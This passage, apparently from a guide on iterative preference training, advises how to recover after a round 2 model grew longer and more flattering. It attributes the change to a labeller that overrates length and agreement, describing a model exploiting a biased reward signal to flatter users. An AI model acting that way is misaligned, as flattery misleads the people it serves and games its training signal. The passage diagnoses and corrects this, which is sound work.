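The developer should next test the checkpoints saved during round 2, since an early one may have improved before the damage began. If none passes, the developer should go back to the round 1 policy. The increase in length and the flattery result suggest that the labeller overrates long answers and agreement. Comparing its labels with human ones on a few hundred of the round 2 pairs would test this. After correcting the labeller, the developer can sample new pairs from the round 1 policy and train for fewer steps.

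Some results will be mixed. If people had preferred the round 2 model 58% of the time but the flattery rate had still doubled, the developer would have to decide whether the gain was worth the harm. This is easier to decide honestly before the round, by writing down the largest acceptable fall or rise for each check.
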